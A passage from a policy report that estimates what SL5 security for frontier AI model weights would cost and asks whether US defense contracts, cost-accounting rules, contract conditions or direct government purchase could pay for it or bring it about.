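| Share spent on security (s) | 25% | 100%: $2.5 billion | 10%: $25 billion |

Whatever the values of m and s, the required revenue is at least the cost of security. Even with an 85% margin spent entirely on security, the middle case would require $1.4 billion a year in contract revenue. The pilot would require $118 million a year, slightly more than the $100 million from a contract paid up to its full ceiling.

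Ten cents of each dollar is about as much as Anthropic had left after its other expenses. Nolan reports that its adjusted operating margin was about 10% in the first half of 2026, rising from minus 13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a margin of 11% for the third quarter. These margins exclude the cost of paying employees in stock and would be lower if it were included. On these figures, a lab that wanted to spend more than ten cents of each dollar on SL5 would have to cut something else or draw on investors' money.

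A lab partly chooses s, the share it spends on security, and it has reasons besides the race with other labs to choose a low one. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model and saves it for wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Ladish argued in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that companies had enough incentive to reach SL3, and some perhaps SL4, but were very unlikely to reach SL5 unless their incentives changed.

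Other demands on the money have grown since then. According to Tully, Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of the infrastructure contracts detailed in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI starts to speed up its own development. A company that believes this will find it hard to take money from research, even for protection it considers necessary.

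A lab can also decide that security comes first, and then it hardly matters which customer pays for it. Anthropic had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tully, nearly all of it from commercial customers. Six months of the middle case would cost $0.6 billion, or about a sixth of that.

### How defense contractors recover security costs

Traditional defense contractors do not have to find all the money for company-wide security in their profit margins. They treat much of it as an indirect cost and charge each contract a share. The method is set out in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.203 Indirect costs* (2026), and it has three steps:

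1. The contractor charges each contract with the costs that belong to it alone, such as the engineers who work on it.
2. It gathers the remaining costs into pools of similar items.
3. It spreads each pool over all the work that benefits, in proportion to some common measure such as the cost of each contract.

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on security and $50 billion on everything else, and allocates the security cost in proportion to its other spending. If defense work accounts for $500 million of the $50 billion, or 1%, the lab assigns $10 million of the security cost to defense work and the other $990 million to commercial customers.

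For a contractor with 90% of its business in defense, the same calculation would assign the government $900 million of each $1 billion. The method suits companies that do mainly defense work, unlike the labs. Defense income was estimated at 0.4% to 1.7% of Anthropic's spending before its dispute with the Department, so it would have covered $4 million to $17 million of each $1 billion. Even the 2.6% upper limit for OpenAI would cover only $26 million.

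The government's share also shrinks as the lab's other sales grow. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If it had held defense contracts worth a steady $100 million a year, they would have made up about 4% of its business in the first period and 0.3% in the second. The contracts would have covered about $43 million of each $1 billion in security costs in the first period, but only $3 million in the second.

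A lab cannot avoid this by leaving its commercial business out of the calculation. Once a contractor has an accepted measure for spreading a pool of costs, it may not remove individual items from that measure. Every item in the measure must carry a proportionate share of the pool, whether or not the government would accept that item as a contract cost. Large contractors often have several layers of pools that feed into one another, as the National Law Review explains, but the same restriction applies to them.

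The better argument for charging the Department more is that costs should follow benefits. A lab could put the cost of defending against foreign states into a separate pool and claim that these defenses mainly serve national security. The claim has some merit, since the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. But weights are also a lab's most valuable commercial asset, and commercial customers use the same weights. An auditor would have good grounds to object if the lab charged most of the cost of protecting them to the Department, which accounts for 1% of its sales.

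Some cybersecurity costs do belong mainly to government work, such as the cost of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a set of checks on the security of defense contractors. iQuasar's *Are CMMC compliance costs recoverable?*, a post on a vendor's forum, says contractors can put these costs into indirect pools and spread them over their government contracts. It argues that the cost is necessary for the work because the Department requires the certification.

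McGuireWoods' *Department of Defense Issues Final Rule on Cybersecurity Standards for Contractors* (2025) is less encouraging. The law firm warns that contractors that have neglected the existing rules may not be able to charge the Department for catching up. Both views can be right if the Department pays its share of the cost of keeping up with a requirement but not of fixing past neglect. Neither view helps much with SL5, which the Department does not require of contractors, so a lab would have to show that protection far beyond the rules was a reasonable business expense.

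These principles look stable. The current text of section 31.203, on indirect costs, took effect in March 2026. The Department of Energy's *RFO Part 31 Model Text* (2025), part of a wider rewrite of the federal procurement rules, still lists the section.

### Fixed-amount agreements work differently

The 2025 awards do not follow this method by default, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and pay a fixed amount regardless of what the work costs. The Department's 2023 guide gives advice on allowable costs only for agreements that base payment on cost records or require the company to share the cost. Fixed-amount agreements also generally need no audit provisions.

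A lab with such an agreement has no pool to charge and no right to a proportionate share, but it is also not limited to one. Even if defense is 1% of its business, it may ask for a price that includes $50 million for security, and if the Department agrees, no accounting rule reduces the amount to $10 million.

The difficulty is getting the Department to agree to the surcharge. Its negotiators have to judge whether a price is reasonable, and under the 2023 guide they should exhaust other evidence, such as commercial prices and market data, before asking for a company's costs. A lab that sells the same model commercially at a much lower price would need to explain the difference. Its three direct competitors could also leave the surcharge out of their prices.

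The Department could help with timing by making advance payments, which the law allows. The 2023 guide mentions large up-front expenditures as one reason to use them, and shielding and secure rooms would fit that description. The parties could also make a security improvement a milestone with its own price, so the lab wouldn't have to fund it out of its margin.

An optional milestone becomes part of an agreement only when the government exercises and funds it. If an agreement ends early, the company may get nothing for a milestone it has not reached, depending on the terms. A lab that started building in the hope of later options could be left with an unfinished secure facility and have to pay for all of the work itself.

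A lab that switches to ordinary cost-based contracts could lose its status as a nontraditional defense contractor. *Contracting Cone*, an online guide from the Defense Acquisition University, defines such a contractor as one that has had no defense contract with full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards for at least a year. If a lab took on a fully covered contract to recover more of its security costs, then to get another prototype agreement it would generally need either to have a nontraditional or small partner or to pay at least a third of the project's cost.

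Security that a lab builds for one contract, such as a separate facility for a military version of a model, may protect only the government's copy of the weights.

### What the sums could buy

Small sums can still pay for useful work. The table shows what each amount could buy if the lab spent all or only 10% of it on security. The estimates again use a cost of $400,000 a year for each specialist.

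| Contract money | All of it spent on security | Ten cents of each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million obligated | Five specialists for a year | $200,000: one specialist for six months |
| $200 million ceiling | The pilot's extra construction and hardware, without staff | $20 million: a feasibility study, a year of attack tests and 27 specialists for a year |
| Four ceilings pooled ($800 million) | Two complete pilots, including ordinary hardware, without staff | $80 million: a fifth of one complete pilot |
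| $200 million to $900 million a year | 17% to 75% of the middle case | $20 million to $90 million a year: 50 to 225 specialists |

The feasibility study and the attack tests have no published prices, so the cost figures for both are rough guesses. A study like the one Nevo proposed would cost about $5 million if it took twelve people a year. It could be the best use of a small budget, because it might narrow the range of cost estimates before a lab committed billions.

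To test its defenses, a lab could hire ten experts to spend three months trying to steal its weights. That would cost about $1 million, which is also the most that RAND's SL3 attackers can spend on an operation. Four tests a year would cost $4 million. Commercial testers lack the government's secret tools, but they could start with an insider's credentials, as Nevo suggests for government tests. A lab still at or below SL3 would probably learn a good deal from commercial tests.

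The specialists are harder to fund this way, because their salaries continue after the agreement ends. Twenty-seven people for one year is also a small addition compared with the 500 in the middle case. With $90 million a year, a lab could employ 225, several times the few dozen security staff that Anthropic had in early 2024. Defense income at the top of the range could therefore help a lab make considerable progress from SL3 towards SL4, even if it paid for little of SL5.

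### How large a contract would change the answer

To pay for the middle case from ordinary contract revenue, one lab would have to earn about $12 billion a year from defense. That is 120 times the yearly value of a 2025 contract ceiling, and more than the $7.2 billion that the government had obligated across all 1,743 AI contracts in the Brookings count. The lab would have to earn that much in each of the five years in the cost estimate, for a total of $60 billion.

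Even a customer of that size would pay only part of the security cost under the traditional method of spreading indirect costs. If Anthropic added $12 billion of defense revenue to its projected $50 billion, defense would make up about 19% of its revenue and would cover roughly the same share of the $1.2 billion security cost, or $230 million.

The threshold is far lower if the Department buys the security as a separate item and pays its full cost. The middle case would then require $6 billion over five years, or 30 times the 2025 ceiling for a single contract. The pilot would require $500 million over the same period, or $700 million if nobody would otherwise have bought its chips and building. That is 2.5 to 3.5 times the ceiling, and the Department would have to obligate the money, whereas a ceiling only sets the most it may spend.

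## Whether contracts could bring about the protection without paying for it

A defense contract could persuade a lab to pay for SL5 from its commercial income, so contract revenue may be the wrong thing to measure. The Department of Defense could refuse to buy from labs with weak security, offer the prospect of much larger orders, or buy the protection separately.

### Why labs that can afford SL5 may not buy it

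Lack of money does not seem to be stopping the biggest labs from reaching SL5. Anthropic's free cash flow in the first half of 2026 was nearly six times the middle-case cost of SL5 for the same period. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), sets out the optimistic view that leading labs have the resources and expertise, want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, and have published plans to tighten security as their models improve. If the labs follow through on those plans, it hardly matters how little the contracts pay.

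But a lab that can afford SL5 may still have too little reason to buy it, because much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. Suppose SL5 costs $1.2 billion a year, as in the middle case, and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that a theft would cost the lab $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion. SL5 then prevents an expected $2.5 billion of harm a year, about twice its cost, but the lab's share of that is only $0.5 billion. A lab that considered only its own losses would not buy it. The harm figures are invented, but the lab would make the same choice whenever SL5 costs less than the total expected harm it prevents but more than the lab's share of that harm.

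The IFP essay points out that a lab that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't follow. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept measures that slowed research by, say, 50% or drove its researchers to a rival. Most measures would do much less harm individually, but adopting them all at once would be very disruptive. He thought labs were gradually tightening security as far as they believed they could, but that this would not stop the most capable states.

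### What the labs have promised

The labs' published policies fit this account. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the labs, reviewed the policies in force around mid-2025 and found that the companies planned only SL3 or SL4 security, even for very powerful models.

| Lab | Strongest protection in its policy | When the lab may do less |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "High" standard, which AI Lab Watch puts at SL2 or slightly better; a stricter "Critical" standard still to be written | A rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards |
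| Google DeepMind | A recommendation of SL4 once AI does nearly all AI research | Other labs do not adopt similar protection |
| Anthropic | A current standard that excludes states specifically targeting the company; a later one, not yet specified, that would cover them | A rival reaches the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards |

All three labs make exceptions based on their rivals' actions, and none of these exceptions mentions a lack of money. OpenAI said it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and Anthropic said it would press the US government to regulate.

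Labs revise these policies, so their actual security matters more than their commitments. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. In December 2026, people familiar with security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Both judgments are informal, but they suggest that the labs advanced at most about one level in 18 months, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew more than tenfold. Security budgets would be a better test, but the labs don't publish them.

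### Security as a condition of sale

A buyer can get security without paying for it by refusing to buy from any supplier that lacks it. Agencies already do this with contractors who handle classified information. The contract then has to cover only the difference between what SL5 costs the lab and what the lab gains from having it.

In the example above, this gap is $0.7 billion a year. At the 40% contribution margin assumed earlier, closing it would take $1.75 billion of yearly contract revenue, compared with $3 billion to cover the whole cost. If SL5 also cost the lab $1 billion a year in slower research, closing the gap would take $4.25 billion of yearly contract revenue.

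These amounts are still well above any lab's known defense income. The top of the range for Anthropic before its dispute was $900 million a year, which leaves $360 million at a 40% margin. A lab with that much to lose could sensibly accept a condition that cost somewhat less, such as building the small pilot facility or making considerable progress towards SL4, but it would have little financial reason to accept SL5.

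A condition that applied to every lab would also bind each lab's rivals, which paying a single lab more would not do. Mitch and colleagues argue that common requirements make firms less reluctant to invest in security, provided each firm trusts that its rivals must meet them too.

How well a contract condition works depends on how much the firm needs the customer. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US schemes for enforcing security standards, in industries from nuclear power to payment cards. A nuclear operator has to comply because it cannot run a plant without a license. But a firm that finds the rules for classified work too burdensome can give up that work if it doesn't rely on government contracts. Frontier labs probably earn no more than a few percent of their revenue from defense, so they could give up defense work too.

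Contract conditions also need to be checked. The Department used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication. Buyers can also undermine their own rules. When the government's approval process for cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services. An agency that badly wants the newest model would face the same temptation, and the Department reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos Preview after banning the company.

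Mitch and colleagues rate a scheme tied to federal purchasing as "medium" for both security and compliance, and a law covering all developers of high-risk models as "high" for both. These ratings are judgments, because there was little public data on how secure firms became under existing schemes. Even the proposed law would aim its performance standards at roughly SL3 to SL4. It would also cap fines at a share of revenue, such as 2%, which for Anthropic would be about $1 billion a year. That is less than SL5 costs in the middle case, so the regulator's power to halt training would probably matter more than the fines.

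It is unclear how close the United States is to such a law. An executive order of June 2026 rejected the idea that security requires a new licensing regime for AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. But by October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) had described an unpublished administration framework as "de facto" licensing. If that description is right, the government may already have a stronger tool than its contracts.

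### Can a lab refuse?

When Anthropic refused the Department's terms, the government's response endangered far more commercial revenue than the defense work was worth. A contract condition can therefore influence a company more than the contract's value alone would.

The Department would find it hard to use this pressure to get labs to SL5. No lab is known to meet even SL4, so if the Department enforced SL5 today, it would have no frontier models to buy. It would have to phase the requirement in over several years, and a lab could reasonably bet that the Department would relax the rule if no supplier was ready by the deadline.

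The Department also wants things other than security from the labs. It demanded that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in October 2026 it issued purchasing guidance to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Each demand leaves the Department with less bargaining power to press for security.

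### What Congress has required so far

Congress has begun to make security a condition of AI purchases. The *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, requires the Department to write security standards for the AI it acquires and to make contractors follow them. The strictest standards must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government's own systems for military and intelligence work.

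The law covers model weights, source code and training methods. It applies to companies with a contract "or other agreement" with the Department, which seems to include prototype agreements like those of 2025. If a lab sells the military the same model it sells to everyone else, a rule to protect that model's weights would in principle require the lab to protect every copy it holds.

But the law covers only AI that the Department acquires, and a lab may not yet have sold its most capable model to anyone. In a letter published in August, Senator Jim Banks suggested that unreleased models may fall outside existing oversight (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Labs can also supply agencies through approved cloud services. A lab that does so need not apply the full set of security controls to its own development systems (Mitch et al., 2025). The Department must also weigh the benefits of any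 requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

Congress set no deadline for the standards but required a progress report by 16 June 2026. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell, compares the standards with the CMMC, the existing security checks on defense contractors, which took years to come into effect after Congress called for them.

Congress wanted the AI standards to build on the CMMC. Four weeks after the progress report was due, the Department of Defense suspended the CMMC's next phase, which was to begin in November. It blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), published under its newer name, the Department of War. The law firm Troutman (2026) cites a government estimate that certification by outside assessors could cost a small firm up to about $593,800. For now the Department relies on self-assessments, which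 failed in 2019, and on some checks of its own. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Department was still reviewing industry's comments in September.

The Department wanted to help small firms and newcomers, so it might still be strict with a lab that has tens of billions of dollars in revenue. But it also wanted to get new technology faster, and frontier models are among the technologies it most wants soon.

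Contract conditions have some force once a company has accepted them. The law firm Freshfields notes that throughout 2025 the Justice Department reached settlements with contractors that had agreed to security clauses but had not complied with them.

A Senate bill would add reporting duties. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. AI contractors with defense deals worth $100 million or more would have to:

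- tell the Department how they protect their models and who has access to the weights;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate;
- report thefts of weights within 72 hours of discovering them.

The bill's security guidance would be voluntary, so it would not require any lab to reach a particular level. All four 2025 agreements would meet the $100 million threshold if it applies to their ceilings, but none would if it applies only to the $2 million obligated to each lab at signing. Regular reports could still help, because the Department can't enforce a security level without knowing what level each lab has reached.

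### From prototype to production

A lab might also invest in security now to win larger orders later. If the lab's prototype succeeds, the Department can follow the 2025 agreement with a production award without holding a new competition. That award can be an ordinary contract or another agreement of the same flexible type.

It is unclear whether any of the four labs has received a production award. OpenAI's agreement was still listed as a prototype in March 2026. At least five of the eight companies' May 2026 agreements for classified networks did not follow from the four 2025 awards, because those five companies had not received one. The values of the May agreements are not public.

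Suppose a production contract would pay a lab $1 billion a year for five years, which is more than any lab's known defense business. At a 40% margin, the contract would be worth $2 billion to the lab. The table shows how much each security investment would have to raise the lab's chance of winning the contract to pay for itself.

| Investment | Cost over five years | Increase in the chance of winning needed |
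|---|---|---|
| SL5, middle case | $6 billion | Impossible: the cost is three times the contract's worth |
| Small pilot facility | $500 million | 25 percentage points |
| Feasibility study | $5 million | 0.25 percentage points |

The calculation leaves out any other benefit of security to the lab. Even so, it suggests that the hope of a production contract could justify planning and perhaps a pilot, but not SL5 for a whole gigawatt.

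For the prospect of production contracts to encourage security, the Department also has to make security one of the grounds for awarding them. If it would as readily buy from a less secure rival, a lab gains nothing by spending more on security.

Freshfields reports that contractors that invested early in meeting defense security rules gained a competitive edge. AI Lab Watch thinks that a lab that moved to SL5 alone would become less competitive, except perhaps in winning government work. But the rules can change after a company has spent the money. The Department suspended the next phase of the CMMC four months before it was due to start, after some contractors had already prepared for it.

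A better reason to start early is that SL5 takes years to build. AI Lab Watch gathered from conversations with security specialists that reaching SL5 in less than about two years would probably be prohibitively expensive. A lab that waited for a production contract requiring SL5 would be unable to reach it in time.

### Buying the security itself

The government could pay for security under a separate contract for a facility, research or testing, rather than buy models and hope that the lab has money left over. The Department would define the work, obligate money for it and pay when it was done. The lab could not spend that money on training its next model.

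The public would bear much of the harm from a theft, so it has reason to pay to prevent one. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the federal government to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

Besides secure data centers, the IFP essay wants the government to buy research and testing:

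- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund tools that repair insecure software and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended.
- DARPA and the National Science Foundation would fund or join research on more secure hardware.
- Intelligence agencies and US Cyber Command would test the defenses of important AI systems every quarter and require quick repairs.

Other forms of support would not need a defense contract. Brundage suggests tax credits for chip makers that speed up work on confidential computing. Thiergart proposes giving labs cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a discount of one cent per kilowatt-hour would save its operator about $88 million a year, nearly the annual value of a 2025 agreement at its full ceiling.

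Mitch and colleagues report that the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already test defense contractors' systems for free. Even a lab with only a $2 million agreement might qualify for these tests, and for the certified equipment reserved for agencies and their contractors. The tests only find weaknesses, so the lab would still have to pay to fix them.

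One objection to direct purchase is that taxpayers would be paying to protect the property of companies that can afford to protect it themselves. A lab might also cut its own security budget once the government started paying. The government could limit both problems by requiring labs to reach SL3 or SL4 at their own expense and paying only for security beyond that level, or by funding research that every lab can use.

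A government facility would not necessarily be safe either, as the suspected breach of CIA and FBI networks suggests.

Section 1513 provides no money for this, although the Department's plan for the standards must identify how to fund them. New money has to come from an appropriations act, whereas section 1513 is part of an authorization act, which mainly sets policy. In mid-October 2026, the fiscal 2027 authorization bill still had separate versions from the full House and a Senate committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The fiscal 2027 appropriations bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a committee draft on 15 November, so the Department could not yet spend any money it might contain for securing the labs.
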